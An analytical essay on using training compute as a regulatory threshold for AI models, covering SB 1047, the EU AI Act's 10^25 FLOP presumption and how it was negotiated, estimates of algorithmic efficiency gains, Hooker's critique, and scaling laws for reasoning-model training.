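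Newsom gave no example of such a model, but the drug-discovery program that proposed thousands of toxic molecules was a small system with a dangerous use. The executive order tried to cover specialised biological models with a lower threshold, and SB 1047 had no equivalent. Restoring the performance test would not have answered Newsom's objection, because the test measured general performance, and a model that is good only at designing toxins would do badly on general benchmarks. The bill therefore left out some dangerous models, but that doesn't mean large general models needed no scrutiny.

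Newsom also criticised the bill for ignoring where a system is used, for instance whether it makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. The setting matters for many harms from AI, but less for those the bill addressed, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it as a writing assistant.

Newsom's most relevant criticism of using compute as a proxy was that the bill was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Scaling laws describe an empirical trajectory of loss rather than capability. The bill's findings contain no analysis of how capability or danger grows with compute, and the Assembly committee had openly considered that the bill's threshold might be too high or too low. Newsom didn't specify what analysis would have been enough. With the veto, he announced a study of the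 risks and capabilities of leading models, to be led by several academics, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li.

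## How does the EU AI Act tie training compute to capability?

The final version of SB 1047 covered every model that passed its compute and cost thresholds, however weak the model turned out to be. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, instead treats compute as evidence of capability that can be wrong. If training a model took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model is among the most capable, but its developer can try to prove otherwise.

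### From operations to systemic risk

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". Companies that offer such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, contains the classification rules. Together with a definition in Article 3, they lead from a number of operations to these duties:

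1. If a model's training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities" (Article 51(2)).
2. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models (Article 3(64)).
3. A model with high-impact capabilities is a model with systemic risk (Article 51(1)).

These provisions don't mention loss, the quantity that scaling laws predict. Instead, they presume that a model trained with enough compute has high-impact capabilities. Article 3(65) then links those capabilities to danger by defining systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. This definition determines which models the law covers, but it isn't evidence that they are dangerous.

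The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, without listing skills or setting a test score, so the standard rises whenever someone builds a better model. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission confirms that it doesn't read the phrase as a fixed level of capability. It asks whether a model is "amongst the most advanced models" when the provider notifies the Commission. The guidelines don't specify how many models that includes.

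The 10^25 FLOP threshold, by contrast, stays the same until the Commission changes it. When negotiators agreed on it in 2023, it matched the definition fairly well, since outside estimates put GPT-4 a little above it. The match gets worse as developers train larger models. A new model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, would still be presumed to have high-impact capabilities even if it scored far below the leading models on every test.

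The Commission can also designate a model individually, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Compute is only one of the criteria in Annex XIII, and the Commission can estimate it from the cost, duration or energy use of the training. Individual designation lets the EU cover a capable model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, which California's final bill could not do.

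In practice, compute has a larger role than Article 51 suggests. A model with high-impact capabilities belongs in the category whatever its training compute. But according to the Commission's guidelines, a provider currently has to notify the Commission only if its model passes the compute threshold or if it makes a sufficiently large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A developer that matched the best models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would not have to report its model, and the Commission would have to find out about it some other way.

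### An approximation or a strong predictor?

The Act explains its use of compute in a recital, a paragraph before the articles, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page. The recital describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", according to the state of the art when the Act entered into force. Under the recital, the Commission should adjust the "initial" threshold over time and supplement it with benchmarks.

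The recital later sets a higher standard, under which thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Compute does not meet that standard, because nobody has shown that it predicts particular dangerous skills. The recital's description of compute as one approximation among several is much easier to defend.

Under Recital 111, the total includes the computation used for all activities meant to improve the model before deployment, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training examples written by an AI model). Scaling laws describe only pretraining, so a model could pass the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP with a smaller pretraining run than the formulas associate with that figure.

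The computation used to generate synthetic data is particularly hard to count. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, Erben and colleagues point out that a developer might have a model write ten answers and keep the best, or write a hundred and keep one. The second approach would take ten times as much computation but could produce the same training example. The developer could also use the same examples to train several models. Erben and colleagues would therefore leave reusable synthetic data out of the count, although they acknowledge that Recital 111 includes it.

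One proposal is to count an operation as training compute if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The proposal's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching through possible future positions to choose each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on the move took about 10^11. The search counts under this rule because it depended on what the program had learned so far. Counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the total.

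Combining existing models also makes training compute harder to count. If a developer builds one model out of ten that each took 10^25 FLOP to train, their compute adds up to 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component's compute, because they argue that the combination mostly draws on abilities its parts already have. They admit that developers could use this rule to hide compute. The rule also relies on a judgement about capability, which counting operations was meant to avoid.

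### How 10^26 became 10^25

The threshold took its final form over a few weeks in late 2023. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), negotiators for the European Parliament, the Council (which represents the member states) and the Commission seemed close to agreeing on 24 October to impose stricter duties on only the most powerful models. Parliament had dropped its plan to apply the same rules to all foundation models.

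Compute was already under discussion. In a paper that month, Google (2023) called criteria based on compute, training data or number of users unsuitable. It wanted binding rules only for general-purpose systems used in high-risk applications, and a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. The privacy association IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria* reports that in early November, Parliament's lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, drafted four criteria with firm thresholds. Germany, France and Italy then refused to accept tighter rules for foundation models, and the talks deadlocked on 10 November (Bareis, 2023).

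The compromise that followed changed substantially between two drafts. The first is in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note to the member states' representatives dated 28 November. The second is the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December.

| | 28 November | 6 December |
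|---|---|---|
| Training compute above which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Number of business users at which a model is presumed to have a significant market impact | 10,000 registered in the EU | No such test |
| Can the provider contest the classification? | Yes | Yes |

The compute threshold fell by a factor of ten in eight days, and the article containing the new number includes no reason for the change. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the deal, describes whether to regulate foundation model developers at all as one of the most heavily lobbied questions in the talks.

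The most likely reason for lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP is that the higher number did not fit the definition of high-impact capabilities. Both drafts define these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. No known model had used 10^26 FLOP, so the November threshold would have missed the most advanced models themselves. At 10^25, the presumption covered GPT-4. Erben and colleagues also think the number was probably meant to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting. Removing the business-user test may have added to the pressure for a lower threshold, because a threshold of 10^26 on its own would have left the new category almost empty.

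On this explanation, scaling laws had no part in choosing between the two numbers. The articles in the drafts don't refer to them. The November draft contained a version of the argument from unpredictability, since it defined models with systemic risk partly as those whose outputs "may not be known and understood" when developers release them. The December draft did not include that definition, and the final Act has only a milder remark, in Recital 111, that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

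The European Commission has defended the use of training compute as a measure more than the specific threshold. Its guidelines explain the presumption by stating that training compute is "considered to be a relevant metric" for identifying high-impact capabilities, citing Recital 111. But Recital 111 contains neither a numerical threshold nor evidence for the link between compute and capability.

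### Contesting the presumption

Article 52(2) lets a provider argue that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The burden of proof is on the provider. According to the guidelines, it can try to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to models that have them.

The European Commission asks for benchmark results, or for forecasts of them if the model isn't finished, and gives "scaling analyses" as an example of a forecasting method. A developer could therefore use scaling research to rebut a presumption that the same research helped to justify. The two uses are compatible because developers can forecast their own next model's test scores much better than anyone can rank different companies' models by counting operations.

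Forecasts matter because the two-week period for notifying the Commission can begin before pretraining starts. The provider has to submit its objections with the notification, when there may be no model to test. Erben and colleagues expect such objections to be hard to support at that stage, but suggest that a provider could compare the planned model's design with existing models.

A good forecast of the provider's own model is not enough, because the Commission will compare the result with the most advanced models at the time of notification, which other companies built. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would presumably have a better chance than one at 2 × 10^26, so the guidelines treat compute more like evidence on a sliding scale than a yes-or-no test.

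A provider that disputes its model's capabilities must still meet a demanding standard: its arguments must be "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. It can't rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses risks that need ongoing assessment. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision and hear its response. A provider whose arguments are accepted must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

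The guidelines appeared on 18 July 2025, two weeks before these duties took effect, so nobody had yet used the procedure they describe. Outsiders may find it hard to tell how often providers have used it since. The December 2023 draft required the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. Under such a system, the only public sign of a successful challenge might be the model's absence from the list.

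### What the Commission's outside experts found

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre worked with 15 outside experts on how to apply these rules. The study by Erben and colleagues came out of that work but doesn't represent the Commission's position. One of the study's four authors is Lennart Heim, who with Koessler had already argued for compute thresholds.

The study's strongest evidence for compute as a predictor is a chart of 231 language models, in which those trained with more compute generally had a lower loss. Compute is less closely linked to capability. The study describes it as weakly correlated with average performance over many tasks and as an unreliable predictor of performance on any one of them, which agrees with the earlier forecasting experiments.

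Erben and colleagues conclude that the correlation between pretraining compute and capability "has weakened". They cite several changes in how developers build models, including more computation when a model answers questions, synthetic data and frequent updates to released models. They also cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, far more than had been usual.

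Their most concrete example is GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to solve 80% of them. Researchers later raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% by fine-tuning it on high-quality synthetic data, which took about 2% of the compute used for its original training. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63%.

These examples show that compute has become harder to interpret, but they don't measure a decline, because the study doesn't compare the correlation in, say, 2022 with the correlation in 2025. The maths results come from models specially trained for one kind of problem, and Erben and colleagues note that small models seem to lack the flexible reasoning of larger ones. They warn that DeepSeek-R1 is a single example and may not be typical.

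Overall, they think a model needs enough pretraining before other techniques can give it advanced abilities. If so, low compute is good evidence that a model isn't among the most capable, while high compute is weaker evidence that it is. That supports exempting models below a threshold from scrutiny more than it supports the AI Act's presumption that every model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities.

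Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, since their developers may have reported too little. This proposal relies on a closer relationship between compute and performance than the study's own analysis supports. Better data or methods would also make a model perform unusually well for its compute. Regulators could use the check to decide which developers to question, but not to show that a developer had cheated.

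### Following the leading models

A threshold could cover all models with a certain level of ability, or only the most advanced current models. Erben and colleagues recommend the second approach, using compute to pick out the top 10 to 20 models for scrutiny. They advise raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because 10^25 would capture too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

Part of their reason is the regulator's workload. Their forecasts of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP, for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, range from 25 to 2,007. Even the later median forecast is 165 models by the end of 2028. If only 20 of those counted as "most advanced", the presumption would be wrong about the other 145, or 88%, unless their providers contested it.

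This approach only requires that the models trained with the most compute include most of the best ones. It allows the level of ability that a given number of operations represents to change from year to year. It also fits the legal text, since Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with other models, and Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art".

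The threshold would need frequent changes to keep up with the leading models. The study puts the growth in training compute at four to five times a year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 set in late 2025 would have to reach between 1.6 × 10^27 and 2.5 × 10^27 two years later to keep its position relative to the largest runs. Erben and colleagues consider tying the threshold automatically to the largest known run, for instance at a tenth of its compute. They note that this would make planning harder for developers and let leading companies influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. They prefer continuous assessment by an expert body, with reviews twice a year.

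The main objection to a threshold that follows the leading models is that a model's danger doesn't depend on its rank. If the tenth-best model in one year can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so when 30 better models exist, but by then the threshold would no longer cover new models of the same ability. Erben and colleagues answer that society may have adapted by then, for example by using other AI models for defence, and that the Commission can still designate a dangerous model individually. The first answer is more convincing for hacking, where defenders can use the same tools as attackers, than for biological weapons, and the second requires the Commission to notice the model.

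So far the Commission has not followed the advice. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, changed other parts of the Act in 2026, but the version dated 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 gives the Commission no deadline for changing it.

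## Does the same amount of compute keep buying the same capability?

Developers can now train a much better model with 10^25 operations than they could when the EU chose that threshold in 2023. A scaling law holds for one combination of model type, training text and method. A better combination shifts the whole curve, so the same compute gives a lower loss. Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and training text was one such improvement. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate that it reduced the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models.

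Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If efficiency has risen by a factor of G, a model trained with C operations performs as well as one trained with G × C operations using the old training methods. Researchers call G × C effective compute.

### How researchers measure efficiency

The cleanest test would be to train models at every scale with the methods of 2012, 2017 and 2023 and compare them. Training the large models this way would cost too much, so most estimates come from models that developers trained for other reasons.

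Ho and colleagues collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on a few standard collections of text. They started from the Chinchilla formula for loss but let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

effective parameters = P × e^(at)

effective tokens = D × e^(bt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are fitted constants. Because compute is proportional to P × D, these gains multiply effective compute by e^(a+b) each year. The fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, which multiplies effective compute by 2.7 each year. People usually round this to three. The 95% interval is about 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly factors of 5.3 to 1.8. The estimate covers only pretraining, and it applies to loss rather than ability.

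Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability instead. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by fitting

score = σ(s × (M − B))

where M is a model's capability, B is a benchmark's difficulty, s sets how quickly scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. If M equals B, the model scores 50%. This makes it possible to compare two models that nobody has run on the same benchmark.

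To estimate efficiency gains from this scale, they assumed that capability equals k × log C + q, where C is training compute and q is the quality of the recipe. They estimated k from families of models that share a recipe, then measured how fast q rose. The result implied that efficiency grew about 6 times a year, but if the true k were half as large, the same data would imply growth of at least 36 times a year.

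### Catching up with last year's models

The highest estimates come from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match an ability some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods. It is harder to measure because nobody knows how well the old methods would have worked with today's compute.

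To measure catch-up progress, MIRI picked several levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level, it fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line and by a factor of 57 in a weighted average of the lines, which MIRI rounded to 60 in the paper's title.

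The higher figure relies on a single level, where the fitted gain was about 30,000 times a year. Without that level, the same weighted average would be about 25 times a year. The fitted line for that level starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for its ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less compute, but MIRI acknowledges that nobody had invented a tenfold improvement in that week.

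Other features of the method raise the estimates. Newer developers may have trained their models to do well on these benchmarks, and the index includes tasks that few developers had in mind in 2023. It also scores reasoning models at their highest effort, which uses extra inference compute that the training figures leave out. A commenter who raised several of these objections still expected the compute needed to match one recent model to fall about 13-fold in a year, so the dispute is mostly about whether the rate is nearer 10-fold or 60-fold a year.

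| Estimate | Models | Measure | Gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Loss | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Several model families | 38 benchmarks | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, median | 2023–2025 | 10 benchmarks | 16 times | – |
| MIRI, weighted average | 2023–2025 | 10 benchmarks | 57 times | – |
| MIRI, overall judgement | Last few years and the next | All evidence | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

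The ranges for the first two rows come from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author recalculated the first range with newer data. His own best guess, including post-training, is a 10-fold gain a year, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. The ranges overlap so much that the studies don't really conflict, and their results all suggest that the gain is probably several-fold a year.

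### What 10^25 operations turn into

Suppose a developer needed 10^25 FLOP to reach some level of ability in 2023, roughly the scale of GPT-4. With threefold gains each year, reaching that level in 2026 takes

10^25 / 3^3 = 10^25 / 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

which is only slightly more than GPT-3 used. Faster rates change the result enormously, because they compound. The table also shows how long the run would take on a single A100 chip at 30% utilisation.

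| Gain per year | Reduction over three years | Compute needed in 2026 (FLOP) | Days on one A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 46,000 |
| 6 times | 216 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 5,700 |
| 8.6 times | 640 | 1.6 × 10^22 | 1,900 |
| 16 times | 4,100 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 300 |
| 60 times | 216,000 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 6 |

MIRI measured the rate of 8.6 times a year at GPT-4's own level on the index, using models released between March 2023 and July 2025, so it fits this example better than the headline figures. At that rate, or even at 6 times a year, the compute needed to train a model as capable as GPT-4 would fall below 10^23 FLOP, the threshold at which the European Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose.

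The last row, which implies that six days on one chip could match a leading model of 2023, is not believable. Several of MIRI's lines cover less than a year, and a rate measured over a few months may not last for three years.

### Where the gains come from

Epoch AI points out that even a tenfold efficiency gain each year seems too fast to come from better algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would imply a gain of about a million times, yet their designs are fairly similar.

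Better data probably explains much of the difference. Developers filter their text more carefully and train small models on the output of larger ones (distillation). An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. This reduction looks like efficiency because the 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

Gains from better algorithms may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that Kaplan and colleagues also tested. According to Epoch AI, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and Chinchilla's rebalancing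 for most of the rest.

That extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude, so the figure of 20,000 is uncertain. But if the pattern is right, small developers gain less from new methods than the yearly averages suggest, and a threshold becomes outdated more slowly for small training runs than the table implies. Efficiency could also jump when developers adopt a new type of model, with years of smaller improvements between jumps.

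### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work.

Hooker's main evidence is that small models keep beating large ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, scored below Llama-3 8B, Command R 35B and Gemma 27B. Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily score by a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years, and a growing number of larger models scored below the best small one. She attributes this to better data, techniques such as fine-tuning and distillation, and new model designs.

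She adds that the metric leaves out much of what makes a system dangerous. A FLOP count is the same whether or not the developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests or connected it to search tools and other models. A developer could avoid the American threshold for biological models by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. One biological model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded that threshold sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models.

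Finally, Hooker argues that no government had justified the compute threshold it chose. Scaling laws reliably predict loss but not harmful abilities, and many are based on fewer than 100 models. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, already occur in models far below the thresholds. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper that draws on her essay, warns that focusing on future models could divert safety staff from such near-term risks.

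Hooker's examples show that parameter count is a poor guide to capability, but they are weaker evidence against compute. Small models now train on so much text that some, like Qwen3-1.7B, use more compute than GPT-3 did. Her small and large models may therefore differ much less in compute than in size. Her examples also compare newer models with older ones, so they show that a given amount of compute produced more capability in 2024 than in 2022, but not that compute had stopped mattering among models built at the same time.

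### Does the reply hold up?

Heim and Koessler accept that efficiency gains weaken the link between a fixed compute threshold and a level of risk, but they expect this to happen gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. A second reply builds on Transformer's observation that the leading language models had always been the ones trained with the most compute. Better methods also help the largest developers, so a general rise in efficiency need not change who is ahead.

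Efficiency gains can fairly be called gradual if that means no threshold suddenly becomes useless. But even a threefold gain each year compounds to a factor of 27 in three years, and the EU has not adjusted its threshold in that time.

The claim about the leading models can be checked against those of 2025, though the compute figures are partly guesswork because most leading companies don't publish them. xAI's Grok 4 came out in July. GPT-5 followed about a month later and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used around a fifth as much training compute. GPT-5 still scored slightly higher on the common scale built by Ho and colleagues, with 2.65 to Grok 4's 2.51.

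The reply is harder to defend in the case of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released that September. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the European threshold of 10^25. It scored 65.9 on the index that MIRI used, where GPT-4 scored 21.5, and it reached the same five-point band as Grok 4 less than three months after Grok 4's release. MIRI's fitted line for that band implies that Grok 4 used roughly a hundred times as much compute. MIRI considered the estimate for Grok 4 too uncertain to include in its main analysis, and similar scores on ten benchmarks don't prove equal ability at dangerous tasks. Still, the European threshold evidently no longer separated the models near the frontier from the rest.

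Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that the leading score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, rose from about 5% to 25% in 2025. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, it rose from about 10% to 25%. According to the article, these gains came largely without bigger training runs, and much of the extra compute went into later stages of training and into running the models.

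So the reply holds only in a weaker form. In 2025, developers with very large training runs still built leading models, but the ranking by compute didn't match the ranking by ability, and at least one strong model used less training compute than the legal threshold.

### A fixed level or a moving frontier

Whether efficiency gains make a compute threshold ineffective depends on whether the threshold is meant to identify models with a fixed level of capability or the most capable models of the day.

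As efficiency improves, a fixed compute threshold cannot keep marking the same level of capability. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold set at 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP by 2026. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through compute, concede in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that hardware and software progress will erode many such measures over time.

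Lowering the compute threshold would make it cover universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler also argue that the rate of efficiency gains is only an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall, because society may get better at defending itself.

A threshold meant to track the frontier has to rise instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives a doubling time of about six months for the compute of leading training runs. If that rate holds, a threshold set at 10^25 in 2023 would need to reach 6.4 × 10^26 by 2026, about 1,700 times the threshold needed to mark the 2023 capability. A threshold left at 10^25 would be too low to track the frontier and too high to mark the 2023 capability.

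A threshold set as a fraction of the largest training run's compute still works when all developers make the same efficiency gains, because the order of models doesn't change. It fails when some developers get more capability from the same compute than others. Suppose regulators in late 2025 had treated Grok 4's training run as the largest and set the threshold at a tenth of its compute. GPT-5, which used a fifth of Grok 4's compute, would have been above the threshold, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which used about a hundredth, would have been far below it.

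Hooker's own proposal is also a moving threshold. She would give extra scrutiny each year to the top 5 to 10% of models, ranked on an index of several measures rather than on compute alone. The number of models selected would depend on how many were released that year, although she says her proposal would guarantee a predictable number. If developers released 2,000 models in a year, the top 5% would be 100 models, many of which might be well behind the best.

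## Do the scaling laws cover reasoning models and other compute spent after pretraining?

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe pretraining, which made up nearly all of a language model's training compute (90 to 99%, according to an Epoch AI article) when the EU drafted the AI Act. Since OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, developers have made models much more capable by using compute outside pretraining. They train models on the models' own attempts at hard problems and on other models' output, and they let models compute for longer before answering.

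### Learning from attempts

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Developers improve that working through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a common version. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and every attempt earns a reward, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then calculates

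advantage = reward − average reward of the 16 attempts

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds some of the time.

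Epoch AI compares o1 with GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably built it from. o1 scored 77% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, up from GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on the hardest MATH problems, up from 50%. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. At the rate Denain found, 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute, the 29-point gain on GPQA Diamond would have taken about 260 times as much compute. Some of o1's gain came from reasoning longer about each question, but Epoch AI expects that spending the same extra compute on more pretraining would have barely changed the scores.

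The AI Act counts this kind of training, but adding less than 10% to a model's total compute rarely moves it across a threshold. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that SB 1047 would probably not have covered o1-preview and o1-mini, two early versions of o1, although the bill was meant to regulate the next generation of leading models.

### Why the total became a worse guide

Epoch AI estimates that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. There is little evidence for the faster rate. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* derives it from o3, which used ten times as much compute as o1 and followed it by four months. Khatri and colleagues report a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Once reasoning training is as large as the rest of the budget, its growth has to slow because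 it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

Suppose that reasoning training starts at 5% of pretraining compute and is increased tenfold twice, while pretraining stays the same. The first increase raises total training compute from 1.05 to 1.5 times the pretraining compute, or by 43%. The second raises it from 1.5 to 6 times, or by 300%. OpenAI's charts for o1 suggest that each tenfold increase in reasoning training adds a similar number of points on a maths test. If so, the two increases would improve ability by similar amounts, even though the second raises total compute much more.

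Ranking models by training compute can now fail even within one company. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the final training run for GPT-5 very likely used less compute than the one for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model because doing the same with one as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time and too many experiments.

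Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would perform equally well, at about a ninth of the total cost. Epoch AI calls the tenfold cut in pretraining a rough estimate from limited data and notes that the size of the cut depends on the benchmark.

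GPT-5 would probably still have exceeded the EU's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. It also estimates that training cost about $500 million for Grok 4 and about $6 million for DeepSeek-V3, which used 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the price per operation was the same for both, GPT-5 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Ranking by compute therefore puts OpenAI's two models in the wrong order but still separates both from much smaller ones.

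A regulator that gave post-training operations more weight in the compute total might have to change that weight as post-training grew. Epoch AI estimates that by late 2024, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Post-training then used about a hundredth as much compute as pretraining, so each added operation was at least a hundred times as useful. If the same rule still held once the two stages used equal compute, an operation would be about equally useful in either, and no constant weight would fit both cases.

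### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to look for a law that predicts the results of this training. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of maths problems a model solves:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of reinforcement learning compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, B sets how steeply the curve rises, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. In one set of runs, B was about 2 for the recipe they recommend, which gives:

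| Reinforcement learning compute | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| 0.1 × C_mid | 1% |
| C_mid | 50% |
| 10 × C_mid | 99% |
| 100 × C_mid | 99.99% |

Under the 2020 law for pretraining, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same percentage, as long as the loss is far from its floor. Under an S-shaped curve, one tenfold increase can bring half of the possible improvement and the next almost none.

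To test the curve, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued the run to 100,000. The results followed the prediction closely. A second test, with a larger mixture-of-experts model, extrapolated from 16,000 to 45,000 chip-hours. Both extrapolations were less than threefold, whereas GPT-3 tested the pretraining trend about 270 times beyond the largest standard run of the earlier study.

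The law also holds only for a fixed model, set of training problems and recipe. In one comparison, calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute. A count of reinforcement learning operations therefore can't rank models that differ in size or recipe. Khatri and colleagues leave to future work laws that include pretraining compute and model size.

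Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one:

R = R₀ + b × log(C / C_ref)

Here b and C_ref are fitted constants. This formula has no ceiling, so it must eventually fail, because no model can solve more than 100% of problems. Cheng and colleagues fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of training on Qwen3-14B, then continued to step 350, almost doubling the compute. Over those first 200 steps, the curves were often nearly indistinguishable. Afterwards, a model trained only on maths stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while one trained on maths and code began to level off. Results from early in a run may therefore not show how close the ceiling is.

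The predictions were reliable for maths and for the average of all the tests, but less so for coding and planning. Training on maths also affected other skills unpredictably. After Qwen and Google's Gemma were trained on the same problems, their scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside maths. A developer that can forecast its model's maths score may still not know whether the same training will improve or damage the skills that worry a regulator.

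These experiments used little compute compared with pretraining. At each of the 200 steps, Cheng and colleagues had the model write 8,192 answers of up to 16,384 tokens. Even if every answer had reached the limit, generating the answers and training the model on them would have taken about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of what Alibaba used to pretrain the model on 36 trillion tokens.

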